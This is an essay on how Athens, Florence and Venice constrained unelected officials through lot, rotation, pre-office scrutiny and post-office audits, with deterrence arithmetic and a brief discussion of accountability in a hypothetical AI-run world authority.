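# Sortition, rotation and post-office audits of officials from Athens to Venice

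## Constraining officials who do not face competitive elections

Sortition means choosing people for public office or duty by lot. Rotation means short terms and limits on holding the same office again, so that many people take turns. A post-office audit is an inquiry into an official's conduct in office that begins after he leaves. Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, the Florentine republic of the later Middle Ages and Renaissance, and the Republic of Venice until 1797 all used some mixture of these devices to restrain powerful men who could stay in power without winning a contested popular election.

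Anyone who gives power to an official depends on him for much of the information needed to judge him. A treasurer knows what he received and paid out, while the people whose money he holds see the accounts he chooses to show them. A governor in a distant town knows which bribes he took, but the people who sent him may not. Economists describe this as a relation between a principal, who delegates, and an agent, who acts. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, says A is accountable to B under two conditions. Both must understand that A is obliged to act in some way on B's behalf, and some rule or custom must empower B to reward or punish A for how he does it. This definition does not require elections, and employees are accountable to their employers in the same sense.

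Elections are one rather coarse way of meeting the two conditions. They come at long intervals, reduce hundreds of decisions to a single verdict, and do not threaten officials who do not want another term. The Athenians did elect some officials, but Landauer, in *Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy*, gives elections at most a peripheral role in Athenian accountability. Magistrates faced the same procedures before, during and after their service whether they were elected or chosen by lot.

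Who counts as B, the party entitled to judge the official, is a separate question, and people argue past each other about it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a participation model, in which the people affected by a decision are entitled to judge the official, from a delegation model, in which the people who entrusted him with power are. The two groups can be the same or nearly the same, or they can differ greatly, as they did in Venice.

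### Four moments at which a check can act

A city can constrain an official at four stages. It can control who receives the office through an election, a lottery or an examination of the candidate's past. It can limit him during the term by making him swear to obey a list of prohibitions, giving him colleagues whose consent he needs, or letting citizens prosecute him while he serves. It can end the term, on a fixed date or early, and bar him from returning. And it can examine him after he leaves office, as Athens did with every magistrate, and punish him for any wrongdoing it finds.

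Grant and Keohane distinguish checks and balances from accountability. Checks and balances prevent an act by requiring someone else's cooperation to complete it; Grant and Keohane's example is the American president's veto. Accountability operates after the act, by exposing, judging and punishing it, as impeachment does, so it can include removing an official partway through a term. It can also prevent misconduct, since an official who expects an inquiry may behave well to avoid it.

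A city with weak control over its officials at one stage needs stronger control at another. Choosing officials by lot gives up most of the control available at selection, because a lottery does not screen out dishonest men, so the later checks have to be stricter. Venice had the opposite problem with its doge, the head of state, who held office for life. He could not be called to account on leaving office, so the Venetians concentrated on the oath he swore at the start and an inquiry after his death.

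### Picking good people and punishing bad conduct

These devices rest on two theories of human behaviour, which Mansbridge (2009), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, calls the selection model and the sanctions model. In the selection model, some people will serve the public faithfully whether or not anyone is watching, so the task is to find them. In the sanctions model, most people will cheat if they benefit from it, so the task is to ensure that they do not. Under selection, principal and agent already share the same objectives, so the principal has little need to monitor or penalise the agent, who usually accounts for his conduct by explaining it. Mansbridge holds that the two models are always mixed in practice, and thinks that politicians, economists and citizens who keep demanding more accountability and transparency are routinely relying on the sanctions model.

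Voters must use one vote both to punish past misconduct and to choose who will govern best, and these aims can conflict. If voters look only to the future, they will choose whichever candidate they expect to govern better. An incumbent who misbehaved but is still the better prospect will therefore survive, and the voters' threat to punish him is empty. The conflict disappears if the difference between candidates is how easily they give in to temptation, because past misconduct is then the best available evidence about future misconduct, and dismissing the offender serves both aims.

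The cities mostly separated screening officials from judging their conduct. Athens examined a man's past and way of life before he took up a post and audited his conduct when he left. A drawback of rotation is that barring reappointment removes the reward that makes elections work, which is another term. An official who governs well gains nothing by it in that office, at least for some years, so the city has to rely on his character, his hopes of some other post and his fear of the audit.

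### The deterrence rule

How much fear is enough? The standard answer comes from the economics of crime. Let $p$ be the probability that misconduct ends in punishment, $L$ the loss the official suffers if it does, and $G$ his gain from the misconduct. He is deterred only if

$$pL > G.$$

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. An offence worth $150 to the offender would still be profitable.

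The probability $p$ is the product of the chances that somebody notices the offence, that somebody then brings a case, and that the judges then convict. If each step succeeds half the time, $p$ is one in eight, and the loss has to exceed eight times the gain. $L$ is everything the official gives up when punished, which can include money he must hand back, rank, citizenship, liberty or life. It cannot exceed what he has to lose, so an official with nothing left to lose cannot be deterred, however good the auditors are. $G$ is what misconduct brings him beyond what honest service would have brought, including non-monetary gains such as favours to relatives or a longer hold on power.

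The rule simplifies a formula by the economist Gary Becker, which Stigler reproduces. The expected utility of an offence is $pU(Y-f) + (1-p)U(Y)$, where $Y$ is the gain, $p$ the probability of being punished, $f$ the fine and $U$ the value the offender puts on money. If he values every coin equally, this reduces to $Y - pf$, which is negative exactly when $pf > Y$. A cautious man, for whom a large loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, gives up at a lower expected fine than the rule predicts, while a gambler may carry on even when the expected fine exceeds the gain.

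It is tempting to conclude that a city should set $L$ at death and save money on auditors. Stigler's objection is that penalties must rise with the offence. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Punishing the innocent does damage too, and in a way that goes beyond the injustice. Let $q$ be the probability that an honest official is convicted anyway. Misconduct now brings him $G - pL$ and honesty brings him $-qL$, so he stays honest only if

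$$(p - q)L > G.$$

With $p$ at 30 per cent and $q$ at zero, the loss must exceed about 3.3 times the gain. If $q$ rises to 10 per cent, the loss must exceed five times the gain. A court that convicts out of anger or party spite, including a popular tribunal, raises $q$ and so makes corruption more attractive.

Repeated offences are also more likely to be exposed. If each offence carries the same independent chance $p$ of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in $n$ offences is $1-(1-p)^n$. A treasurer who skims from the chest every month at a 10 per cent risk has a 72 per cent chance of exposure within the year, while one who sells a single enormous contract runs the 10 per cent risk only once. Stigler infers that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums. This is a problem for controlling officials, because routine audits are best at catching small,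 regular thefts.

Stigler says that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. An auditor who expects to need the audited official's favour next year will find reasons to lower $p$.

### Three cities

Athens was a democracy from the reforms of Cleisthenes in 508/7 BC until 322 BC, with brief interruptions. Only adult male citizens took part, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, known as metics. Watson (2010) quotes a textbook estimate of 50,000 citizens, 25,000 metics and 100,000 slaves among the adult men of 431 BC, which would make two men in seven citizens. Historians dispute the number of citizens in the following century; Hansen (2006) defends about 30,000 against colleagues who prefer 20,000. Citizens voted in the assembly, sat as jurors in large courts and, by Landauer's count, filled perhaps 700 magistracies, most of them by lot, including the 500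 seats on the council. That is one post for every 29 to 43 citizens, depending on the population estimate. Landauer stresses that nobody could punish a voter or a juror for his vote, although speakers and magistrates answered to the assembly and the courts.

From 1282, Florence had a government based on its guilds, the associations of merchants and craftsmen. The republic lasted, with interruptions and long stretches of control by the Medici banking family, until the Medici became hereditary dukes in 1532. The chief executive was a board of priors, later joined by a presiding officer called the standard-bearer of justice; together they formed the Signoria. Officeholders had to belong to a guild and have paid their taxes, and from the 1290s the city barred a list of powerful old families, the magnates, from serving as priors. Women, wool workers without a guild of their own, and the people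 of the subject countryside had no share in government. A tax survey of 1427 recorded about 37,000 inhabitants, well under half of the usual estimates for the years before the plague of 1348. A few thousand men at most qualified for the highest offices at any one time.

Venice drew its officials from a narrower group still, and its system lasted longest. From 1297 the city gradually restricted its Great Council to a hereditary class of patricians. According to the historian Filippo de Vivo, in *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture*, this class numbered between 1,500 and 2,500 men in the early modern period, or about one in a hundred residents of a city that had nearly 200,000 by 1600. Manual work disqualified a family, though commerce did not, and the guilds had no representatives. The Great Council elected most officers, including the doge, whom it chose through a committee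 of 41. A Senate of some 250 debated policy, and the Council of Ten handled state security. Patricians voted constantly, but the electorate and the pool of candidates were the same small group. Posts rotated, and more powerful posts had shorter terms, but de Vivo finds that a limited number of families repeatedly returned to the most powerful councils.

Of these cases, only Athens was a democracy. In Venice, a ruling class policed its own members. The patricians did this with some success by the standard of the delegation model, but Venice does poorly by the standard of the participation model because ninety-nine in a hundred Venetians had no say over the men who governed them.

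### A world authority run by AI

Here, a world authority is a hypothetical single body with final power over all states. Its AI-run administration, also hypothetical, is one in which artificial intelligence systems make most day-to-day decisions, such as which permits to grant, where to send inspectors and how to divide a budget, even if people hold the top posts. An overseer is a person or body outside that administration with the power to inspect it, stop it or punish those responsible.

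The idea of a world authority is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it from ancient thought through Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to settle disputes between kings. Dante argued that such a ruler would not be corrupt, because someone who possessed everything would have nothing left to covet. In the deterrence rule, $G$ would be zero. This is hard to believe, since a ruler who owns the earth can still want to keep it or leave it to his son. Kant feared that laws would lose their force as a government extended its range, and that a soulless despotism would end in anarchy. John Rawls followed him in the twentieth century. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, by contrast, has argued that a world state is inevitable, because only a world state can end states' struggles for recognition.

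Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a superintelligent machine. He thinks a singleton will more likely than not arise eventually, and sees real advantages in one, above all an end to arms races. But he points out that a bad singleton would face none of the outside correctives that act on a badly run state today, which are being overtaken by rivals, intervention by neighbours, emigration, and the example of better-governed countries as models for reform.

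That absence weakens elections too. Voters judge a government partly by comparing things like prices and courts with those of other countries, which a world electorate could not do. Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, adds that people could no longer "vote with their feet", a check he values in its own right, and that a global state would worsen existing weaknesses of the democratic process.

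A second difficulty concerns the electorate. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl argues in *Can international organizations be democratic?* that they cannot be. Grant and Keohane reach a similar conclusion about present conditions because they see no global public. They mean that no legal institution defines a worldwide body of citizens and that few people think of themselves as members of one. In surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. A world authority would create a legal body of citizens, since everyone would be subject to its laws. But the lack of a shared identity would remain, and voters might back their own region's candidate whatever he had done. Elections would also apply only to the few people at the top, who would be far removed from the thousands of decisions that AI systems made in their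 name each day.

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability that work in world politics without elections, but a world authority could escape four of them. States supervise the World Bank through its executive board, whereas they would be subordinate to a world authority. Governments can withhold their dues from the United Nations, but an authority that levied its own taxes would not need dues. Investors can refuse to lend to a government when they can put their money elsewhere, under a legal order that the government does not control. A world authority would leave them no such place, and it would have no peer organisations to censure it. The remaining mechanisms are superiors disciplining subordinates, courts, and reputation. All three were available in Athens, Florence and Venice, whose citizens also had to restrain their officials mostly by internal means.

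## Athens: choosing officials and jurors by lot

In the fourth century BC, popular juries settled most disputes over the conduct of Athenian officials. They confirmed or rejected new officeholders, heard appeals when the Council condemned a magistrate, and gave the final verdict on the accounts of men leaving office. Anyone who could bribe a jury could escape the other checks, and the Athenians took more trouble over selecting jurors than over selecting anyone else.

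### From the ticket to the courtroom

Athens drew lots every year to choose 6,000 jurors, according to Malkin and Blok's *Greeks Drawing Lots* (2024). Jurors had to be over thirty, owe no debts to the state and have their civil rights. On each court day, further draws decided which of them would sit, and where. The *Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or one of his pupils around 330 BC, describes these daily draws in detail and is the main source for what follows.

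Athens drew its jurors tribe by tribe. Cleisthenes had formed the city's ten tribes from villages and neighbourhoods (demes), giving each tribe a share of the city, the coast and the interior. A juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of the first ten letters of the Greek alphabet, alpha to kappa. The letter marked his section, one of ten in each tribe, all of roughly equal size. On arrival the jurors dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner became the ticket-hanger, who fixed his section's tickets one above another in a column. Aristotle says the city chose ticket-hangers by lot because a permanent one might tamper with the results.

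The tickets stood in columns on a kleroterion, a slab with rows of narrow slots to hold them and a tube running down one side. Each machine had five columns, one for each section, so a tribe's ten sections would have needed two machines. The magistrate filled the tube with black and white dice, one white die for every five jurors he needed and black ones for the remaining rows, and let them out one at a time. Each die applied to one row of tickets. If it was white, all five men in the row served, and if it was black, they went home.

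Suppose the city needs a single court of 500. Each tribe supplies 50 jurors, 25 from each machine, so each machine gets five white dice. If 30 men turn up from each section, their tickets fill 30 rows and the magistrate adds 25 black dice. Each man has a one-in-six chance of serving, and the five men in a row are chosen or rejected together.

A successful juror then drew a counter from a vase. The counters were lettered from lambda onwards to distinguish them from the section letters, with one letter for each court sitting that day. An official had already drawn lots to decide which letter went up over which court. The juror showed his counter to the presiding archon, who put the juror's ticket into a chest for that court so that he could not enter a different one. Aristotle reports that once the courts were full, two magistrates drew dice from two boxes, one with the colours of the courts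 and the other with the names of the presiding magistrates, to assign a magistrate to each court. Neither litigants nor jurors could know before that morning who would try which case.

Modern readers took a long time to picture all this because they thought *kleroterion* meant a room. *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece* (Demont 2010) recounts how the American archaeologist Sterling Dow solved the problem in the 1930s. Dow found the word carved on marble blocks that had rows of notches on the other side. He concluded that the notches held the tickets, which made sense of Aristotle's account.

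The blocks are much later than the text, though. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, dates the inscribed group he studied to the 160s BC. He connects it with Athens' recovery of Delos in 167, which brought in trade and, with it, lawsuits. One of Dow's blocks has 300 slots in what seem to be six columns, an arrangement that suits a period when Athens had twelve tribes. Demont thinks the machines of the early fourth century were probably wooden. Reconstructions of the classical machine therefore combine second-century stones with a fourth-century description. The *Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023), a report on a digital model that follows Dow's drawing, uses five columns of fifty slots. It calls the use of two machines for each draw a hypothesis that the finds do not prove.

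### Why there were so many draws

Dice determined at random who served and counters determined at random where, so sorting the men by letter beforehand seems to add nothing. Aristotle does not explain how a man got his letter. Dow assumed that the letters were also assigned at random, but then could not see why the Athenians used five columns when ten would have been quicker. Another classicist, Victor Bers, has stressed the ritual side of these long sessions. On that view, some of the apparently wasteful steps were ceremony that showed everyone present that nobody had fixed the result.

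Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, explains the allotment of jurors through its history rather than by a single purpose. He argues from Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* that in the 420s groups of neighbours and old comrades sat in the same court for long periods, so a litigant who knew which court would hear him knew whom to approach. Ancient tradition names Anytus, later one of Socrates' prosecutors, as the first man to bribe an Athenian jury, when he stood trial for losing the fortress of Pylos in 409 BC.

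By about 390 the city was assigning lettered groups of jurors to courts at random, but jurors found a way round this. In Aristophanes' *Wealth*, of 388, men hold several letters each to improve their chance of a seat, or of a seat in a case where somebody was paying. On Carawan's reconstruction, the city responded by moving the machines from local centres to the agora, the main square, where each man had to present himself with his own section even if he held spare tickets. Fragments of another comic poet, Euboulus, place the machines in the agora by about 370.

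Carawan thinks the letters kept a regional balance. If men from the same district got the same few letters, a row of five tickets would always include someone from each of a tribe's three regions. His best evidence is a lawsuit of 348 BC in which the speaker assumes that two men with the same name and deme would have identical tickets. This is suggestive, but most of the reconstruction rests on jokes in comedies, and Carawan presented it in a short conference paper. The general pattern is easier to accept than the details. The system of the 330s looks like the product of several repairs, and the Athenians making them would not have stopped to remove a step that had become redundant.

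### What it cost to buy a jury

The gain from all this is easy to calculate. A defendant who knows the 501 men who will try him needs 251 of them. If he has to pay before the draw, he must buy the same share of the whole pool of 6,000:

$$\frac{251}{501} \times 6000 \approx 3006.$$

A man who bribed 3,006 of the pool would have only about an even chance of a majority on his jury, because the jury is a random sample and may include fewer bribed men than average. To be 95 per cent sure of a majority, he would need to bribe about 3,210.

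These figures assume that every unbribed juror votes against him. If 200 of the 501 would have sided with him anyway, he needs only 51 more in a known court and about 611 in the pool. The ratio is still twelve to one, the size of the pool divided by the size of the court, so random assignment protected small courts most. Private suits worth up to a thousand drachmas went to juries of 201, where he needed 101 bribes if he knew the jurors. For some major public cases the city joined three courts of 500, where he needed about 750. With random assignment, he would have needed roughly 3,000 bribes for either jury.

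Jurors earned three obols, or half a drachma, a day. If a vote could be bought for ten days' pay, 251 votes would cost 1,255 drachmas and 3,006 would cost 15,030, which is five times what the city gave its ten commissioners for temple repairs. Bribing more jurors would also make secrecy harder to keep. If each man approached had a one-in-a-thousand chance of informing, the chance of at least one doing so would be 22 per cent with 251 bribes and 95 per cent with 3,006. The briber could not check how the jurors voted. Each had a pierced ballot for the plaintiff and a solid one for the defendant, and Aristotle notes that jurors voted with a hand closed over the stem so that the litigants could not see which ballot they cast.

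The calculation slightly overstates how hard it was to bribe a jury. Not all 6,000 came every day, and a briber in the agora at dawn could ignore the men who had not turned up. With 2,000 present he would need to bribe 1,002, although he would have very little time to find them. The draw also did not protect against a speaker who misled the jury, or against prejudices that most of the pool shared.

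### Offices filled by lot and by election

Choosing officials by lot prevented people from buying an appointment, but it did little to stop them from bribing the man appointed. Jurors were harder to bribe because each sat for a day, in a crowd, on a case he had not known about that morning. A magistrate served for a year and everyone knew who he was, so a contractor who wanted a favour could wait for the result of the draw and then go to see him. To guard against this, the Athenians relied on numbers and gave most duties to boards, usually of ten men. Aristotle approves of the transfer of the Council's judicial powers to the people because small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones, by money or by influence. The Council also used to choose the designs for public buildings and for the robe of Athena, but when the Athenians came to think that it was playing favourites, they gave the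 job to a jury selected by lot.

The posts and their limits were as follows.

| Post | Number | Method | Term | Could a man hold it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 500, fifty from each tribe | Lot | One year | Once more in his life |
| President of the Council's standing committee | One at a time | Lot | A night and a day | No |
| Nine archons and their secretary | Ten, one from each tribe | Lot | One year | No |
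| Most civil boards | Usually ten each | Lot | One year | No |
| Generals | Ten | Vote of the Assembly | One year | Yes, without limit |
| Military treasurer, festival fund commissioners, superintendent of springs | A handful | Vote | From one Panathenaic festival to the next | No |

The Council prepared everything the Assembly voted on. Each tribe's fifty councillors took a turn as its standing committee for 35 or 36 days, in an order set by lot. The committee's president kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries where the city stored its treasure and records. He served for one night and day and could never hold the post again, so he had little time to misuse the seal or keys. Because the post changed hands every day of a 354-day year, about seven in ten councillors must have held it. The archons had once been the leading men of the state, but in Aristotle's day they organised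 festivals, prepared cases for trial and presided in the courts. The civil boards leased the silver mines, inspected weights, set the price of bread according to the price of barley and wheat, ran the prison and repaired the roads.

The number of such posts is disputed. Landauer's figure of about 700 includes the Council. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, argued for about 700 magistrates in addition to the 500 councillors, against an earlier estimate of 350. He began with the roughly 325 whom Aristotle lists outside the Council and added between 90 and 129 from inscriptions and speeches. He inferred another 100 to 200 because Athens had many state sanctuaries that must have had administrators, though no trace of them survives. The case for more than 350 is strong, but this last group is an educated guess.

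Hansen reckoned that about 8 per cent of men over thirty were in office in any given year, assuming 1,200 posts and 21,000 adult male citizens. He later came to believe that there were 30,000 citizens, which would put the share between 5 and 6 per cent. On either estimate, an ordinary man had a realistic prospect of serving. Most of the work was part-time, he adds, and a small group of keen men could have held many posts by entering the lottery for a different one every second year. Only volunteers seem to have entered. Demont describes the bronze plates that candidates used in the fourth century, some of which the Athenians engraved several times. One passed from Phainippos of Oe to Diodoros of Phrearrhioi, who belonged to another tribe.

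The Assembly elected the city's most powerful officials, the ten generals, instead of choosing them by lot. It also elected the cavalry commanders and other officers, and it could re-elect all of them every year. Pericles won the generalship fifteen times, and the historian Thucydides thought that under him Athens was a democracy in name but was in fact ruled by its foremost man. The ban on holding office again, which applied to posts such as market inspector, did not apply to generals. The Athenians evidently judged that experience in war was worth the risk of repeated terms. Since neither the lot nor rotation limited these officers, the city relied on an examination before the term, a vote in the Assembly ten times a year on whether magistrates should stay in office, an audit at the end of the term and the threat of prosecution.

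### Dokimasia

Every new official, whether chosen by lot or by vote, had to pass an examination called the dokimasia before taking office. A court alone examined most of them. The outgoing Council examined the next year's councillors, and both the Council and a court examined the nine archons. The Council could once reject a man outright, but by Aristotle's time he could appeal to the jurors, whose decision was final.

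The examiner asked a prospective archon who his father, mother and grandfathers were, and to which deme his father belonged. He also asked where the man's household shrines and family tombs were, whether he treated his parents well, whether he paid his taxes and whether he had served on campaign when the city called him up. The candidate produced witnesses to each answer. Then the examiner asked whether anyone wished to accuse him, and if somebody did, both sides spoke before the vote. If nobody did, a single member originally cast a vote as a formality, but the Athenians later made all the members vote because a dishonest candidate might have paid off his accusers. Archons who passed stood on a stone in the agora and swore to govern by the laws, to take no presents, and to dedicate a golden statue if they broke the oath.

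The examination tested a candidate's citizenship, family duty and public service, but not his ability. Nobody asked a future archon whether he knew any law, although he would preside over inheritance lawsuits. The examination also gave enemies a chance to raise a man's political past. The speeches that Lysias wrote for such hearings, in the years after a brutal oligarchy ruled Athens in 404/3 BC, are largely about which side the candidate had been on.

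Hansen uses a speech by Aeschines to reconstruct a law that applied the dokimasia and the final audit to anyone who managed public money or public works for more than thirty days. The law was meant to stop men from avoiding these checks by claiming to be officials of some kind but not, strictly speaking, magistrates.

### Why the Athenians used lots

Malkin and Blok point out that no ancient source explains why the lot was a good way to fill offices. Historians have to infer the reasons from the practice, and they disagree.

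The nineteenth-century historian Fustel de Coulanges thought the Athenians used the lot to let the gods choose their officials. Hansen replied that no reliable source shows a religious origin for the practice. Demont has reopened the question. Homer's warriors pray before they draw lots for a champion. Plato, in the *Laws*, lists the lot among the recognised titles to rule and describes it as dear to the gods. According to Aeschines, the Athenians held the annual draw for magistracies in the sanctuary of Theseus. In 352/1 BC they sealed opposite answers to a question about sacred land in a gold jar and a silver jar, then sent to Delphi to ask Apollo which jar to follow.

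Malkin answers that Greeks used lots to share out land, booty and sacrificial meat, asking the gods only for their blessing. In the *Iliad*, Zeus, Poseidon and Hades draw lots for the sky, the sea and the underworld, and there is no higher god whose will they could be consulting. Malkin writes, "The gods do not decide; they preside." The dokimasia also counts against the religious view, since it would be odd if a jury could overturn a divine choice the next month because the man had neglected his parents. Demont's evidence does establish that the ceremony had a sacred setting, which probably helped people accept the outcome.

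Democrats would have explained the use of lots by equality. Herodotus has a speaker praise the rule of the people because it fills offices by lot and holds power to account, and Aristotle calls the lot democratic and election oligarchic. Bernard Manin, in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), argues that the lot gave every volunteer the same chance of holding power, and that the Athenians combined it with rotation because they distrusted professionals. But a lottery is equal only among those who take part, and the oligarchs who seized Athens in 411 BC also used lots, within a restricted group of wealthy citizens. The Athenian lottery was democratic because of the number of citizens who took part. Blok adds that office was an honour, which most Greeks expected to go to people of high birth, wealth or merit. They accepted lots for dividing meat far more readily than for choosing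 magistrates.

Blok offers a third explanation, that the lot was first meant to reduce competition within the elite. Losing an election is an insult because it shows that the people preferred someone else, whereas losing a draw is nobody's fault. According to Blok, Solon introduced the lot for the archons soon after 594 BC, to choose among candidates the city had already selected from its richest men. Demont is less sure of the date because Aristotle contradicts himself on it. Either way, the Athenians soon dropped the practice, took it up again in 487, and extended it widely only after 462. Greeks elsewhere also used lots to reduce conflict. After a civil war, the small Sicilian town of Nakone drew the names of enemies from two urns, thirty from each side, and declared each pair brothers.

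The need to prevent bribery explains the jury machinery better than the other theories do, but it cannot explain why the Athenians first chose archons by lot. They had been doing so for more than seventy years by the time of the Anytus trial, and the elaborate tickets and dice came even later.

Hansen argues that the Athenians chose officials by lot so that the ship of state would have no captains. James Wycliffe Headlam's *Election by Lot at Athens* (1891) had argued much the same, that an unelected magistrate could not set himself up as a rival to the Assembly. This seems the best account of the developed democracy of the fourth century, when the posts were numerous, brief and mostly dull. It also fits a change that Aristotle records. The Athenians used to elect the Council's secretary, and they chose such distinguished men that the secretary's name appears on treaties, but by Aristotle's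 day they filled the post by lot.

### The complaint about competence

Ancient critics of the lot mainly complained that it put ignorant men in charge and rewarded the greedy. Xenophon's Socrates says that the true rulers are those who know how to rule, not those who were chosen by lot, were elected by "just anyone", or gained power by force or fraud. His objection therefore applies to voting too. Plato distinguished two kinds of equality, one that gives everybody the same and one that gives more to those who deserve more. He preferred the second and gave the lot a small role in his ideal city only to avoid the hostility of the many. An anonymous oligarch of the fifth century, whose pamphlet survives among Xenophon's works, claimed that the common people wanted allotted offices for the pay.

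One reply appears in Plato's own *Protagoras*, where Socrates observes that the Athenians assume every citizen has some competence in public affairs. Another, found in Herodotus and Euripides, is that the people governed by taking turns, so the qualities of a single officeholder mattered less than they would under a king. The worry also seems exaggerated for some duties, where a mistake did limited harm. Ten city commissioners shared the job of seeing that nobody hired a flute-girl for more than two drachmas and that the dung collectors dumped their loads at least ten stadia, a little over a mile, from the walls.

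These replies are less convincing for the ten treasurers of Athena, who looked after the statue of the goddess, the golden figures of Victory and the temple's money. Solon's law restricted this post to the richest class, presumably because a rich man had something to lose if money went missing. The law was still in force in the fourth century, but Aristotle says nobody applied it, and whoever drew the lot served, however poor he was. The Athenians were trusting a stranger of unknown ability with a fortune for a year, though they made him receive the treasure in front of the Council and checked his accounts at the end of his term.

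## Athens: the audit every official faced on leaving office

Every Athenian official leaving office had to go through the euthyna (plural euthynai), an examination of his accounts and then of his general conduct, at which any citizen could accuse him. The politician Aeschines told a jury in 330 BC that nobody who had held a public trust was exempt. His list, quoted in *Auditing in the Athenian state of the golden age* (Costouros, 1978), includes priests and priestesses, the trierarchs (rich citizens who each paid for and commanded a warship), the Council, and the Areopagus, the old council of former archons who sat for life. A man who had handled no public money still had to file a statement that he had neither received nor spent any.

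### From the auditors to the courtroom

Within thirty days of leaving office, an official had to hand his accounts to ten auditors (logistai). The Athenians drew these auditors by lot from all citizens, along with ten advocates (synegoroi) to assist them. Efstathiou suggests in *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens* that the auditors dealt mainly with the figures, while the advocates questioned the official about bribes or misused funds and argued the case against him in court. Aristophanes gives the advocates' pay as a drachma a day, twice what a juror earned.

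The auditors compared an official's accounts with the decrees and other documents in the Council's archive. Some boards also published their figures on stone. An inscription of 434 BC, part of which Costouros translates, records the income and spending of the commissioners building the Parthenon. They received 25,000 drachmas from the treasurers of Athena and paid 16,200 to the sculptors of the pediment figures. A suspicious reader could check the 25,000 drachmas against the treasurers' own accounts, where the sum should have appeared as a payment.

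Faraguna's *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* treats the handover to the next board as practically a third stage of the audit. It cites the French historian Pierre Fröhlich, who counts the handover among the duties of anyone leaving a post that involved public funds or property. An incoming treasurer had good reason to count the treasure carefully, since he would have to answer for any shortage a year later.

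After checking the accounts, the auditors took the official before a jury and presided over the hearing. A herald asked who wished to accuse him. Historians are not sure whether an official whose accounts were clean also had to appear. Demosthenes implies in *On the Crown* that he did, saying that the auditors brought him into court and that his rival Aeschines made no complaint. If all 700 or so magistrates appeared within the thirty days, the courts dealt with more than twenty a day. Most of these hearings must have been formalities in which nobody made an accusation.

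Even after an official got through the hearing, any citizen could bring a complaint against him to the examiner (euthynos) for the official's tribe. There were ten examiners, one for each tribe, and each had two assistants. The Athenians seem to have drawn the examiners by lot from the Council. They sat in the agora by the statues of the heroes after whom the tribes were named. The accuser wrote on a whitened board his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he proposed. The offence could be against the accuser or the city, and it did not have to involve money.

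It is uncertain how long they sat because the only papyrus of the relevant passage is damaged. The Greeks wrote numbers with letters, and the letter here is either a gamma, for three, or a lambda, for thirty. Efstathiou prefers three days and thinks this was long enough to collect complaints. An accuser with only three days would have needed to have his evidence ready before the first hearing ended, whereas thirty days would have given him time to look for it.

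If the examiner thought there was a case to answer, he sent private complaints to the judges who handled lawsuits for that tribe. He sent public ones to the thesmothetai, six of the nine archons, who could bring the official before a second jury, whose verdict was final. Efstathiou argues that the accuser then had to return and launch a formal prosecution, so a complaint could lie dormant for years if he did not. He relies partly on a late fifth-century decree quoted by the orator Andocides. Faraguna considers the decree probably spurious, which weakens the argument, but the trial of Aeschines independently supports it.

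Scholars also disagree about the age of these arrangements. Efstathiou thinks that the Athenians changed the audit radically around the time they restored democracy in 403/2 BC. Oranges (2021), in *Euthyna*, a study of the known cases, argues that the differences between the fifth and fourth centuries were small. P. J. Rhodes (2022), reviewing her book in *Oranges (A.) Euthyna*, found this persuasive and thought it credible that the system began after 462/1, when the reformer Ephialtes took away most of the Areopagus's powers.

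### What a conviction cost

Aristotle lists the penalties that followed from the auditors' findings. A man convicted of embezzlement repaid ten times the sum the jury found he had taken, and one convicted of taking bribes paid ten times their value. A man convicted of lesser maladministration, which the Greeks called *adikion*, paid only the assessed sum if he paid before the ninth of the year's ten prytanies (the tribes' turns as the Council's standing committee). Late payment doubled this sum but not the tenfold fines.

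In the deterrence rule, $pL > G$, a tenfold penalty makes the loss $L$ equal to $10G$, so the gain cancels out:

$$p \times 10G > G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

An official who cares only about money is therefore better off staying honest once his chance of conviction passes one in ten, however much he could steal. Auditors don't have to be very effective to reach that threshold. If exposure, prosecution and conviction each succeed 47 per cent of the time, the overall chance is just above 10 per cent.

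Simple repayment is a much weaker deterrent. If a man who gained 100 drachmas by favouring a contractor had to pay back 100 when caught, he lost nothing by trying. Even a doubled payment would deter him only if he expected at least an even chance of conviction, and he could avoid the doubling by paying promptly. Simple repayment makes more sense for negligence, where the official had gained little and the city mainly wanted to recover its losses.

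The tenfold penalty has two weaknesses. If juries also convict honest men, with probability $q$, the condition becomes $p - q > 1/10$, so a court that convicts 15 per cent of thieves and 6 per cent of honest officials fails to deter theft. The fine also deters only as far as the city can collect it. Suppose a treasurer with property worth 3,000 drachmas steals 6,000. He owes 60,000, but the city can take at most his 3,000 and the 6,000 he stole, which is one and a half times his gain, so the fine deters him only if his chance of conviction is above two in three. The Athenians added to the loss by depriving public debtors of their civic rights, but they also took care to keep the money from disappearing before the audit.

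### Restrictions before discharge

Aeschines, in *Against Ctesiphon*, quotes a law that barred officials from leaving the country before they had submitted their accounts. He imagines a listener objecting and answers that an official might profit from public money or public business and then run away. The official also could not consecrate his property to a god, make a votive offering, dispose of his goods by will or have himself adopted into another family. A man adopted into a poorer family gave up his claim to his own father's estate, which would have left the city less to seize. Aeschines compares these restrictions to holding the man's property under attachment until the audit was over.

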